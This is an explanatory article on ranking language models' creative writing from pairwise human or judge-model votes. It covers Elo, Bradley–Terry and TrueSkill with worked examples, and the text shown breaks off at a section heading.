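# Scoring creative writing by language models with TrueSkill and pairwise human ratings

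## Why is creative writing scored by comparing pairs?

Pairwise evaluation ranks language models by how well they write. Two models respond to the same prompt, a person reads both texts and picks the better one, and a statistical method turns many such choices into a score for each model. Chess federations rank players in much the same way and for a similar reason, since they can't measure a player's strength directly but can record who won each game.

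An *output* is a text that a model writes in response to a prompt. A *rater* is a person who compares outputs, and a *judge model* is a language model that does so in a person's place. In a *comparison*, one rater judges two outputs for the same prompt, and the result is a win, a loss or a tie. A *rating system* uses many comparisons to give each model a number, called its *rating*. The system then uses two models' ratings to predict a *win probability*, the chance that a rater will prefer one model's output to the other's.

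### Stories have no answer key

A *fixed-answer benchmark* is a test made of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths problems, and it is scored by counting the correct answers. A fifty-word story with a twist ending can't be scored this way, because one prompt can lead to countless valid stories, as Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) point out in *LitBench*, a collection of story pairs from a Reddit writing forum. One story may be original but clumsy, and another polished but dull, and no rule settles which is better. Readers' judgments are not arbitrary, though. Fein and colleagues cite work from 1982 by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, in which expert readers agreed well when they ranked creative prose and poetry.

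BLEU and ROUGE, two standard automatic measures, score an output by counting the words and phrases it shares with a reference text that a person wrote. This is a rough but usable check on a translation, because good translations of the same sentence tend to look alike. It works poorly for stories, because two good stories can have little wording in common. A good ghost story set in a lighthouse would score close to zero against a reference story set in a hospital.

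Absolute scoring needs no reference text. A rater reads one output and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10, either for the whole text or for each item on a rubric (a list of criteria). *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes one project in which crowd workers rated 1,056 stories from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including coherence and surprise, and another in which ten creative writers applied 14 yes-or-no tests to 48 stories. Rubrics leave a record of why each text got its score, an advantage that Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *JudgmentBench*. But someone has to list the qualities of good writing in advance, and a text gets no credit for any quality the list omits. A rater's overall impression also tends to influence the scores for separate criteria.

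A comparison asks for less. The rater needs no list and no fixed idea of what a 7 means, only a preference.

### Lenient and strict raters

Two raters who think equally well of a story may score it differently, with one giving it a 7 out of 10 and the other a 5. Suppose two raters agree that model A's stories are exactly one point better than model B's, but one scores more generously. Each model has written ten stories, and each story goes to one rater. By chance, the more generous rater gets most of B's.

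| | Score for each A story | Score for each B story | A stories read | B stories read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 9 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Strict rater | 6 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

Model A's average is (2 × 9 + 8 × 6) / 10 = 6.6. Model B's is (8 × 8 + 2 × 5) / 10 = 7.4, which is 0.8 points higher, although both raters prefer A.

Suppose each rater instead reads an A story beside a B story. The lenient rater would score them 9 and 8, the strict rater would score them 6 and 5, and both choose A. If a score is the story's quality q plus the rater's leniency l, then (q_A + l) − (q_B + l) = q_A − q_B, so the leniency cancels. Differences in spread stop mattering too, because each rater casts one vote per comparison, whether they use the whole scale or only 6 to 8.

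A rater's severity cancels out when the same person reads both texts, so absolute scores can benefit too. In *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), a study of chatbots that help students revise essays, the same teacher scored a student's first and final drafts, so most of the teacher's severity cancelled out when the scores were subtracted. Another remedy is to subtract each rater's average from their scores and divide by their spread, as Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) did with translators in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. This works only if each rater scores many texts and no rater happens to get an unusually bad set.

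Pairwise comparisons discard the size of the difference, so a narrow win and a large one count the same. They also produce a winner even when both stories are bad. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, argues that losing the size of the difference is tolerable when the scores were unreliable to begin with, but that anyone who needs an absolute threshold needs more than wins.

### Do raters agree more when they compare?

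Mostly they do, though the size of the gain varies a great deal and little of the evidence comes from fiction.

An early test, *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018), compared three methods of rating restaurant descriptions. It took 100 outputs from each of three text-generation systems, and three crowd workers judged each output by every method. The first method was a six-point scale. The second was magnitude estimation, in which a text twice as good as a reference text gets twice its number. The third, also called RankME, applies magnitude estimation to all the competing outputs together. Agreement on overall quality, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.41 with the six-point scale, 0.60 with magnitude estimation and 0.68 with RankME. Agreement on naturalness was 0.12, 0.27 and 0.42.

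This is weaker support for comparison than it looks. Most of the gain on quality came from the new scale, not from ranking. The figures also come from workers who judged one criterion at a time. When workers judged all the criteria in a single task, agreement on quality was 0.22 or lower under every method, and agreement on informativeness was higher with the six-point scale (0.93) than with RankME (0.72). Asking about one criterion at a time seems to have mattered at least as much as the answer format. RankME did prove practical. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019), in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, used it on 20 systems and a baseline, with workers ranking five outputs at a time.

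Comparison can improve accuracy as well as agreement when judgments can be right or wrong. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023), crowd workers judged students' short answers with 73% accuracy when sorting them into categories and 86% when comparing them.

The widest gap between pairwise comparison and rubric scoring comes from law. Yang and colleagues prompted a model to write outputs at three levels of quality for each of 30 legal tasks, and practising attorneys judged them both ways. The rankings from pairwise comparison had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for the rubric, and comparing pairs took less than half the time. With only three outputs per task, though, one swap between neighbours cuts the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so this measure exaggerates small differences. The gap was smaller for individual judgments, where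 comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%.

Art experts show a similar but milder pattern. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with each expert both comparing and rating the same paintings. Agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.795 from comparisons and 0.697 from 1–5 ratings. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, which alone could have raised agreement, but comparisons still produced higher agreement when Zhao and colleagues equalised the numbers. The advantage tended to be larger on the more subjective criteria, which suggests comparisons may also help with fiction.

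Results from translation are less encouraging. Song and colleagues had the same professional translators judge English–German translations one at a time and side by side. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.235 when the translators marked errors in one text. It rose to 0.359 when they marked errors in two texts side by side, but only to 0.240 when they simply chose the better text. Most story evaluations use this simple choice. Song and colleagues suspect that weighing two whole passages is hard, and side-by-side agreement was highest on the shortest passages. Their passages averaged about 72 words, while the stories in *LitBench* average 550.

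The best evidence for stories is indirect. In *EvolvR*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) used existing 1–5 scores to check whether raters agreed more on the difference between two stories' scores than on the score of one story. They did on five of six criteria. Agreement on coherence rose from 0.484 to 0.590, but on empathy and engagement it rose by only 0.008, and on complexity it fell slightly. The analysis included no direct comparisons of stories. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports 500 direct comparisons, on which any two annotators agreed 77% to 85% of the time, but has no matching scores to compare them with. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) collected both kinds of judgment. Three annotators scored each text, but only one voted on each pair, so agreement on the votes is unknown.

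Studies of judge models disagree about whether comparisons are more reliable than absolute scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that a judge model had rejected and rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The verdict flipped in about 35% of comparisons but 9% of cases with absolute scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), some judge models scored two sets of answers almost equally, in one case 0.19 points apart out of ten, but when they compared the answers, their choice of winner often changed on a repeat. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) supports comparisons. It calculated the highest reliability that a single judge model could reach with unlimited prompts. With rubric scores on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, this was between 0.600 and 0.798, depending on which judge models were included. With comparisons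 it was 0.986. Rubric scores may also work especially poorly for prose. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judge models graded reliably overall, but the essay questions never separated the systems under test.

These findings can all be true because Anand measured whether judge models agree about which system is better, while Tripathi and colleagues measured whether an irrelevant change sways the verdict. Judges that all reward a confident tone will agree closely with one another. Human raters could also share a bias like this, so higher agreement is a good reason to prefer comparisons but doesn't prove that raters are responding to the quality of the writing.

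### Where the method comes from

The idea of scoring by comparing pairs dates to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone published a model of how people choose between two things. He thought people do this more reliably than they put a value on one thing. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the other main model, Bradley–Terry, to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, and Arpad Elo's chess ratings followed around 1960. In 2006 Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel of Microsoft published TrueSkill, a system for matching players in online games. Within a decade, the organisers of machine translation contests were using it to rank translation systems from a sample of comparisons. Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, asked the public to vote between two unnamed chatbots' answers. In 2025 and 2026,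 leaderboards such as EQ-Bench Creative Writing applied such ratings to fiction, with language models doing much of the judging.

### From prompt to leaderboard

In an example evaluation, three models, A, B and C, each write one story for each of 100 prompts, under the same instructions and length limit, which makes 300 stories. The evaluator then removes the models' names, because a rater who knows that a famous model wrote a story may judge it more kindly.

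For each prompt, the evaluator forms three pairs: A with B, B with C, and A with C. The order of the stories within each pair is random. Anand found that judge models chose the same system 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

A rater reads both stories and votes. Designs differ here. Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, a study of visual design that followed nearly all these steps, made professionals pick one output and explain the choice, while the study of incremental instructions offered five degrees of preference. Suppose that our raters simply pick a winner, with one rater for each pair. The 300 comparisons come out like this:

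- A beats B in 60 of 100.
- B beats C in 60 of 100.
- A beats C in 70 of 100.

The simplest summary is each model's share of wins. A won 130 of its 200 comparisons, or 65%, B won 50% and C won 35%. This ranking is fair because every model was compared with the same opponents equally often. It would not be fair if a fourth model, D, were added and compared only with C. If D won 65 of 100 comparisons, its share would equal A's, even though A was also compared with B, which is stronger than C. A rating system corrects for this by finding the ratings that best fit all the results together, so a win over a strong model counts for more than a win over a weak one. Hopkins and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model for this step. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every model's rating changes no prediction.

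Finally, the evaluator has to report how uncertain the ratings are. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B, that result is consistent with a true win rate of about 50% to 70%, so on these votes alone A's lead could be large or almost nothing. A leaderboard with a single number for each model doesn't show this uncertainty.

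## How do Elo and Bradley–Terry turn votes into scores?

Elo and Bradley–Terry use the same formula to predict how often one model will beat another. Elo takes the votes one at a time and adjusts the two models' ratings after each one, while Bradley–Terry finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together. For a finished set of votes on stories, Bradley–Terry is the better choice, mainly because the order of the votes doesn't affect its ratings.

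### From ratings to win probabilities

If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the win probability is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A and B have equal ratings, A's probability of winning is one half. If A is 400 points ahead, the probability is 10/11, or about 91%. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) expresses this as odds of 10 to 1. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The 400 is a chess convention that sets the size of a point, as choosing Celsius or Fahrenheit sets the size of a degree.

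The formula can also convert a win rate into a score gap. If A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, the matching gap is 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)).

| A's share of wins against B | A's lead in points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 35 |
| 60% | 70 |
| 70% | 147 |
| 90% | 382 |
| 99% | 798 |

When one model leads another by 35 points on a leaderboard, raters still prefer the lower-rated model 45% of the time.

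### Elo adjusts the ratings after every vote

In Elo, every model starts with the same rating, say 1500. After each comparison, A's rating changes like this:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is the result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss (a tie usually counts as one half). E_A is the win probability the formula gave before the vote. The difference S_A − E_A is larger in size when the result is more surprising, and the K-factor, K, converts it into rating points. With K = 32, a win between equally rated models raises the winner's rating by 16 points and lowers the loser's by 16. A model 400 points ahead gains about 3 points if it wins and drops 29 if it loses. Boubdir and colleagues give 16 and 32 as the usual K-factors in chess, with the larger one for novices, whose ratings need to change more.

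Elo scores depend on the order of the votes. Suppose models A and B both start at 1500, K is 32, and each beats the other once. If A wins first, it rises to 1516. It is now the favourite, so it loses about 17.5 points when B wins and ends near 1498.5. If A loses first, it falls to 1484, then gains about 17.5 points when it wins and ends near 1501.5. With the same two votes, the model that won more recently ends with the higher score.

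A three-point difference hardly matters, but long runs of wins or losses can distort the scores much more. In the running example, A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons. If all 60 wins came first, A would finish roughly 400 points behind B, and if all 40 losses came first, A would finish almost 500 points ahead. Evaluators wouldn't deliberately order votes this way, but one who processed every horror prompt before every comedy prompt could get a mild version of the same problem if A were better at horror.

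This happens because each new vote partly overwrites the earlier ones. With K = 32 and two closely matched models, each new vote between them reduces the effect of earlier votes on their rating gap by about 9%. After 25 more votes, a tenth of the original effect is left. With a smaller K, the effect of earlier votes fades more slowly, but the ratings also take longer to move away from their starting values. With K = 1, the 100 votes between A and B would put A only about 17 points ahead, although a 60% win rate should give a 70-point gap.

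Boubdir and colleagues tested both effects by simulating 1,000 votes between two models and shuffling their order. The ratings were stable when one model won 60% of the time, but when it won 51%, they kept crossing, and a single order could easily put the weaker model on top, especially with a large K. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 shuffled orders made them much steadier. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), a leaderboard for jokes, also averages Elo ratings, over ten shuffles, as a check on its main method, Bradley–Terry.

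### Bradley–Terry fits all the votes at once

The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model a number θ, and the win probability is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

The Bradley–Terry curve is Elo's curve in different units, with e in place of 10 and no division by 400. An evaluator converts θ to the Elo scale by computing 1500 + 400θ/ln 10, so a difference of one unit in θ equals about 174 Elo points.

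The next step is to choose the θs. For any set of θs, the formula gives a probability for each vote that raters actually cast. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the likelihood. If w_ij is the number of times that model i beat model j, then:

likelihood = the product, over all i and j, of P(i beats j)^w_ij

The best-fitting ratings are those that maximize this product. The order of the votes doesn't affect the ratings, because multiplication gives the same result in any order.

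When only A and B are compared and A wins 60 of 100 votes, the likelihood is p^60 × (1 − p)^40, where p is A's win probability. This is largest at p = 0.6, so the fitted probability equals the observed win rate. The gap in θ is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, or about 70 Elo points.

With a third model, the records have to fit together. A is about 70 points above B, and B is about 70 above C, so those two records imply that A is about 141 points above C. That predicts that A will beat C 69.2% of the time. In the direct comparisons A won 70%, which implies a gap of about 147. The two routes nearly agree, and the fit settles on a compromise between them:

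| Pair | Observed win rate | Fitted gap | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 72 | 60.3% |
| B over C | 60% | 72 | 60.3% |
| A over C | 70% | 145 | 69.7% |

With B at 1500, A gets 1572 and C gets 1428. The predicted wins don't exactly match the record for any pair, but they do match each model's total. A is predicted to win 60.3 times against B and 69.7 times against C, which adds up to the 130 wins it actually had. In every maximum-likelihood Bradley–Terry fit, each model's predicted wins add up to its actual wins.

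No formula gives the maximum directly, so it has to be found by repeated calculation. Zermelo's method from 1929 is simple enough to do by hand. It defines a model's strength as e^θ and starts every model at a strength of 1. A model's new strength is its total wins divided by a sum over its opponents, in which each opponent contributes the number of comparisons divided by the two models' combined strength. For A this is 130 / (100/2 + 100/2) = 1.3. B gets 1.0 and C gets 0.7. Repeating the step brings the strengths closer to the ratio 1.52 : 1 : 0.66, which matches the ratings above. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equation so that it converges much faster. On simulated tournaments with 1,000 players, his version needed 12 rounds on average and Zermelo's about 1,270. With three models, either version finishes in a fraction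 of a second. Standard logistic regression software also works if each vote is entered as a row with +1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for the rest.

Elo is a rough way of climbing towards the same maximum likelihood as Bradley–Terry. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the slope of the log-likelihood as one model's rating changes. For a single vote, this slope is proportional to S − E, the difference between the actual and expected scores that Elo uses in its update. Each Elo update is therefore a step uphill based on one vote, with K setting the length of the step. Because K stays fixed, the ratings don't settle at the maximum but keep moving around it as new votes arrive. Bradley–Terry uses the slope from all the votes together and stops where it is zero. The two methods are close enough that *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) proposes a joint name, "Bradley-Terry-Élő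 models".

### Why a scale needs an anchor

Only differences between ratings matter, so ratings of 1572, 1500 and 1428 for A, B and C fit the votes just as well as 572, 500 and 428. Someone therefore has to choose a reference point for the scale.

There are several ways to anchor the scale. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sets one model's θ to 0 and measures the others from it. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) sets the average θ to 0. Sequential Elo keeps the average at the starting rating, because the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser loses.

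The choice has no effect on predictions but can mislead people who follow a leaderboard over time. Suppose an evaluator keeps the average at 1500 and adds a weak model, D, 300 points below C. If the gaps between A, B and C stay the same, their ratings all rise by 93 points to keep the average at 1500. A goes from 1572 to about 1666 even though its stories haven't improved. If B had been fixed at 1500 instead, A's rating would not have changed.

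For the same reason, ratings from separate fits aren't comparable. In December 2023, GPT-4 Turbo led the leaderboard in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) with 1217. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, leads the example that comes with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's software package for computing such leaderboards, with 1124. The lower number doesn't mean that chatbots got worse, because the two ratings come from different votes on different sets of models and aren't on a common scale.

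### What happens to a model that never wins

Suppose D loses all ten of its comparisons with B. If D's rating were 400 points below B's, the probability of that result would be 39%. At 800 points below, it would be 91%, and at 1,200, 99%. Lowering D's rating always fits the votes better, so no finite rating fits best and the estimate goes to minus infinity. A program that searches for one will stop at some large negative number that depends only on its stopping rule. Similarly, the estimate for a model that always wins goes to plus infinity.

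This can easily happen in a small evaluation. A model with a 10% chance of winning each comparison has a 35% chance of losing ten in a row.

Scores can also become infinite when every model has won some comparisons and lost others. Fang and colleagues give the general condition for finite scores, which the mathematician L. R. Ford proved in 1957. For every way of dividing the models into two groups, each group must contain a model that has beaten a model in the other. Suppose A and B each win some of their comparisons with each other, and so do C and D, but A and B win every comparison with C and D. The gap between the two pairs is then infinite.

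The usual remedy is to add mild prior information. Newman's version amounts to giving every model two fictitious comparisons with an average opponent, one won and one lost. If B is that average opponent, D's record becomes one win and eleven losses, which puts it about 417 points below B. After 100 straight losses, D would be about 802 points below B, so further losses still lower its rating. The effect on other models' ratings is small when there are plenty of votes. In the running example, the fictitious comparisons cut A's lead over B from 72.4 points to 71.9.

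Another option is to subtract a penalty from the logarithm of the likelihood. The penalty grows as the θs move away from zero, and if it uses squared θs, as is common, it has the same effect as a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. With either a prior or a penalty, the rating of a model that never wins depends heavily on the strength chosen, so evaluators should report what they used. Readers can trust that such a model is near the bottom, but not the exact gap between it and the other models.

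Sequential Elo avoids infinite scores because each loss subtracts fewer points as a model's rating falls. But D's score depends on K and on how many times D has lost, and it would keep falling if the losses continued.

### Why Chatbot Arena changed its method

Chatbot Arena started with sequential Elo. In its launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (May 2023), LMSYS, the research group that created the site, explained that it expected Elo to rank many models without comparing every pair, place a new model after relatively few votes and put all the models in a single order. The first leaderboard used about 4,700 votes and rated nine models between 858 and 1169. Its top two, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, were 87 points apart, which predicts that users would choose Vicuna over Koala 62% of the time.

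The ratings turned out to be unstable. That December, LMSYS described how it had tried to find a K small enough to keep the ratings steady but large enough to let new models climb quickly. It ended up recomputing Elo over 1,000 shuffled orders of the votes. The averages were consistent, but the error bars from the same shuffles were too wide.

LMSYS switched the Arena from Elo to Bradley–Terry after concluding that Elo's advantages for chess didn't apply there. Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits chess because players improve and decline. It also lets anyone update two players' ratings without consulting every past result, which helps because chess is played all over the world. The Arena had its whole voting history in one place, and most of its models never changed, so it had nothing to gain from giving recent votes extra weight. After the switch, the average ratings stayed very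 similar and the ranking hardly changed, but the ratings were more stable and the error bars more accurate.

Bradley–Terry assumes that each model stays the same, but companies can change a hosted model without notice. LMSYS had been pooling the votes for two versions of GPT-4. When it separated them for the new method, the older version rated 1201 and the newer one about 1152, a gap that predicts a 57% win rate for the older version. Users may have preferred the older version, but the gap could also have arisen because the site's users changed between the two periods or because the older version had never faced the models that arrived later. To find out, LMSYS put the older version back on the site and collected new votes.

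A creative writing evaluation can avoid much of this trouble by having each model write all its stories at the start and saving them. Every rater then judges the same fixed set of texts, whenever the votes come in, so there is little reason to use sequential Elo. Sequential Elo makes more sense for a live service where the quality being measured drifts and recent votes are more informative. Arena, the company that now runs the site, uses an online method of this kind for a separate project that ranks players as well as models. It notes that such a score adapts to change but never converges.

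### Why people still say "Elo"

The name "Elo" remained in use after the change because the formula and the scale stayed the same. LMSYS labelled the new ratings "MLE Elo", where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimation. Arena says it normally multiplies the fitted numbers by 400 and adds 1000 to put them in the range of chess ratings, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". Multiplying by 400 is right for a fit in powers of 10, but with the θs used here it would turn a 60% win rate into a lead of 162 points instead of 70.

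*SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, also fits a Bradley–Terry model and presents the results as Elo ratings. Ameli and colleagues describe the Arena's method as the Elo rating system more than a year after its switch to Bradley–Terry. Arena's own recent pages use "Arena score" instead, and its April 2026 policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, confirms that the rankings come from the Arena-Rank software, which fits Bradley–Terry.

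On a leaderboard, "Elo" often means only that the scores use the chess scale. The quickest way to tell whether Elo or Bradley–Terry produced them is to look for a K-factor, which a Bradley–Terry fit doesn't have.

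## How does TrueSkill work?

TrueSkill stores two numbers for each model, an estimate of its skill, μ (mu), and the uncertainty about that estimate, σ (sigma), whereas Elo and Bradley–Terry give each model only one number. One vote changes μ a lot when σ is large and very little when σ is small. Because the size of each update depends on how uncertain the ratings are, TrueSkill doesn't need a K-factor, the constant that sets the update size in Elo.

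Microsoft first used TrueSkill on Xbox Live, its online gaming service, where new players need fair opponents after only a few games. When TrueSkill is used to evaluate writing, the models are the players and each comparison is a game.

### Skill, performance and ties

*TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, 2006) introduced the model. In this model, every player has a true skill that nobody can observe directly. The current belief about that skill is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The skill has about a 68% chance of being within one σ of μ and a 95% chance of being within two.

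In each game, a player's performance differs from their skill by a random amount, drawn from another bell curve with spread β (beta). A language model's skill is how well it writes on average, and its performance is how good one story seems to one rater. β has to account for everything that lets the worse model win, such as a weak story from the better model, a rater with unusual taste or a careless click.

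The higher performance wins. If the two performances are closer than the draw margin, ε (epsilon), the game is a tie.

If we knew both skills exactly and ties were impossible, the win probability would be:

P(A beats B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / (√2 × β))

Here s_A and s_B are the skills, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, spread 1) that lies below x. The formula includes √2 because both performances vary. This is the Thurstone model, and its curve is very close to the logistic curve of Bradley–Terry. A player whose skill is higher by β wins 76% of the time, according to the documentation of the *TrueSkill* Python package. *The Math Behind TrueSkill* (Moser, 2010) gives 80%, which is slightly too high.

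With the usual β of 25/6 (about 4.17 points), a 60% win rate corresponds to a skill gap of 1.5 points and a 70% win rate to 3.1. In the running example, A's lead over B and B's lead over C add up to 3.0 points, which predicts that A will beat C 69.4% of the time. The logistic curve gave 69.2%.

The draw margin comes from the share of ties. For two equally skilled players:

P(tie) = 2Φ(ε / (√2 × β)) − 1

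If 10% of such comparisons end in a tie, ε is about 0.74 points. If raters have to pick a winner, ε is 0.

A tie is evidence that two performances were close, and it can reduce uncertainty more than a win does. With the package's default settings, two new players who tie both stay at μ = 25, and their σ falls from 8.33 to 6.46. If one wins, σ falls only to 7.17, because a win puts no upper limit on how much better the winner might be.

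### What one vote changes

Suppose ties are impossible and one model beats another. With W for the winner and L for the loser, the update starts from two quantities:

c² = 2β² + σ_W² + σ_L²

t = (μ_W − μ_L) / c

The first, c, measures the total uncertainty about the result, which combines luck in the two performances with doubt about the two skills. The second, t, is the winner's lead before the vote in units of c, and it is negative if the winner was the underdog. The new values are:

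μ_W ← μ_W + (σ_W² / c) × v(t)

μ_L ← μ_L − (σ_L² / c) × v(t)

σ² ← σ² × (1 − (σ² / c²) × w(t)), for each model with its own σ

The two functions are v(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t) and w(t) = v(t) × (v(t) + t), where φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t.

The function v measures how surprising a result is. It is 0.80 when the models had equal ratings, 0.06 when the winner was ahead by two units of c, and 2.37 when the winner was behind by two. Multiplying v by σ²/c gives the rating change in points. A larger β increases c and makes each change smaller, so ratings change more slowly when performances vary more, as *Rapid Skill Capture in a First-Person Shooter* (2014) notes.

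The function w lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much the uncertainty σ shrinks. It is 0.64 for an even match. When the gap is two units, it is 0.11 if the favourite wins and 0.89 if the underdog wins. An expected result hardly reduces σ because it adds little information to the earlier votes.

How much a model's rating changes depends on its own uncertainty, σ, so the winner's gain can differ from the loser's loss. Suppose a new model with σ = 8.33 beats an established one with σ = 1, and both have μ = 25. The new model gains 5.4 points and the established one loses 0.08. In Elo with a single K, both ratings would change by the same amount, so a few votes on a new model could noticeably shift an established rating based on hundreds of votes.

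If ties are possible, the only change for a win is to subtract ε/c from t before computing v and w. A win then counts for slightly more, because the winner must have been ahead by more than the draw margin.

### Two votes, worked through

The standard settings are μ = 25, σ = 25/3 and β = 25/6. Suppose models A and B are both new, ties are impossible, and A wins the first vote.

Then c² = 2 × 17.4 + 69.4 + 69.4 = 173.6, so c = 13.18. Both models start with the same μ, so t = 0, v = 0.798 and w = 0.637. Each μ moves by 69.4/13.18 × 0.798 = 4.2 points, which puts A at 29.2 and B at 20.8. Each σ² is multiplied by 1 − 0.4 × 0.637 = 0.745, so each σ falls to 7.19.

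A is now 8.4 points ahead. TrueSkill predicts that A would win 76% of further comparisons, because the σs are still large. If the skills were certain, the prediction would be 92%.

Now B wins the second vote, which is an upset. Here c² = 34.7 + 51.8 + 51.8 = 138.2, so c = 11.76 and t = −8.41/11.76 = −0.715. That gives v = 1.30 and w = 0.764. A's μ falls and B's μ rises by 51.8/11.76 × 1.30 = 5.7 points, so B overtakes A.

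| | μ of A | μ of B | σ of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any votes | 25.0 | 25.0 | 8.33 |
| A wins the first vote | 29.2 | 20.8 | 7.19 |
| B wins the second vote | 23.5 | 26.5 | 6.08 |
| *If A had won the second vote instead* | 31.0 | 19.0 | 6.56 |

A second win for A would have moved each rating by only 1.8 points.

### Why the calculation is only approximate

A and B have identical records, with one win each, but B is three points ahead because TrueSkill simplifies its probability distributions for their skills after every vote.

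By Bayes' rule, the new belief about a skill is the old belief multiplied by the probability of the vote at each possible level of skill. After A's first win, the exact belief about A's skill s is proportional to:

(bell curve with mean 25 and spread 8.33) × Φ((s − 25) / √(2β² + σ_B²))

The second factor is an S-shaped curve that is close to 0 for very low skills and close to 1 for very high ones. Multiplying by it removes much of the left side of the bell and keeps most of the right, so the result is lopsided and no longer normal. Each further vote multiplies in another such curve, and soon a mean and standard deviation can't describe the result.

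TrueSkill avoids this by replacing the lopsided curve with the normal curve that has the same mean and variance. Herbrich and colleagues chose this normal curve because it differs least from the exact curve, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After the first vote, the mean of 29.2 and the spread of 7.19 are exactly right, and only the shape is wrong. The second update starts from the wrong shape, so its results are no longer exact.

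TrueSkill also discards the correlation between the two models' skill estimates. After A beats B, later evidence that B is strong should also raise A's estimate. But TrueSkill stores only a separate μ and σ for each model, so A's rating does not change if B later beats C.

An exact calculation would multiply all the S-shaped curves together, so the order of the comparisons wouldn't matter, as in Bradley–Terry. A and B would both return to 25.

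### The order of the votes still matters

The error can be much larger than three points. Suppose A wins six of ten comparisons with B, and the evaluator uses the standard settings with no ties. A 60% record should put A about 1.5 points ahead. But A finishes 6.2 points behind B if the six wins come first, and 9.4 points ahead if the four losses come first.

In the first of these orders, A leads by nearly 17 points after six straight wins, and its first loss is so surprising that it cuts the lead by 13 points. The standard settings make such swings larger because they imply that half of all pairs of new players are at least 8 points apart, a gap at which the better player wins 91% of games. That assumption may suit a video game with both beginners and experts, but two language models can easily be as close in skill as A and B. A smaller starting σ, with the same β, would make the early rating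 changes smaller.

Few random orders contain streaks this long, so the usual remedy, as with Elo, is to average the ratings over many shuffled orders. In the two-vote example, averaging over the two possible orders returns both models to 25.

Schumacher, Frishkoff and colleagues (2016) used this remedy in *Predicting the Relative Difficulty of Single Sentences With and Without Surrounding Context* to rank 120 sentences by how hard they were to read. They treated each sentence as a player, and the sentence that a crowd worker found harder won the game. Each sentence was compared with five others, which made 300 pairs. Each pair appeared in both orders on the page and received seven judgments per order, for 4,200 in total. Workers could also answer that they couldn't decide, which counted as a tie, but they did so only about 2% of the time. The final ranking averaged 50 runs of TrueSkill.

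That ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the grade levels an experienced reading teacher gave the same sentences. This is good evidence that votes from non-experts can produce a sensible order, though it doesn't show how much of the agreement came from averaging. Reading difficulty is also easier to agree on than literary quality. Workers who often disagreed with the majority were removed from the data, which would be hard to justify when rating stories.

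Averaging over different vote orders removes the effect of any one order, but not the effect of which raters and stories were sampled. Another way to remove the order effect is to pass over all the votes repeatedly, refining the approximation for each vote until the approximations stop changing. Herbrich and colleagues planned an analysis of this kind for historical chess games. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model is simpler for votes on stories.

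### Features for players who change or join teams

Human players improve with practice, so TrueSkill adds a little uncertainty before each comparison by replacing σ² with σ² + τ², where τ (tau) is normally 25/300, or about 0.083. Moser explains that without τ, σ would only shrink, and an improving player's rating would become harder and harder to change.

Stories saved before the first vote can't improve, so τ only does harm when they are rated. With the standard settings, σ for two evenly matched models levels off at about 0.79, however many votes they receive. From then on, each new vote between them reduces the effect of earlier votes on the gap between their ratings by about 2%, and after roughly 100 more votes only a tenth of that effect is left. Microsoft tells players that a late win counts more than an early one against opponents of the same skill.

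The evaluator should therefore set τ to 0 explicitly, since the Python package defaults to 0.083. This doesn't remove the order effect, which appeared in the ten-vote example even though τ was already 0.

TrueSkill also handles team play, another feature that writing evaluations rarely need. It adds up the performances of each team's members and compares the totals, which lets it estimate individual skills from team results. A model that writes alone is a team of one, so the equations above apply unchanged.

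### The cautious score

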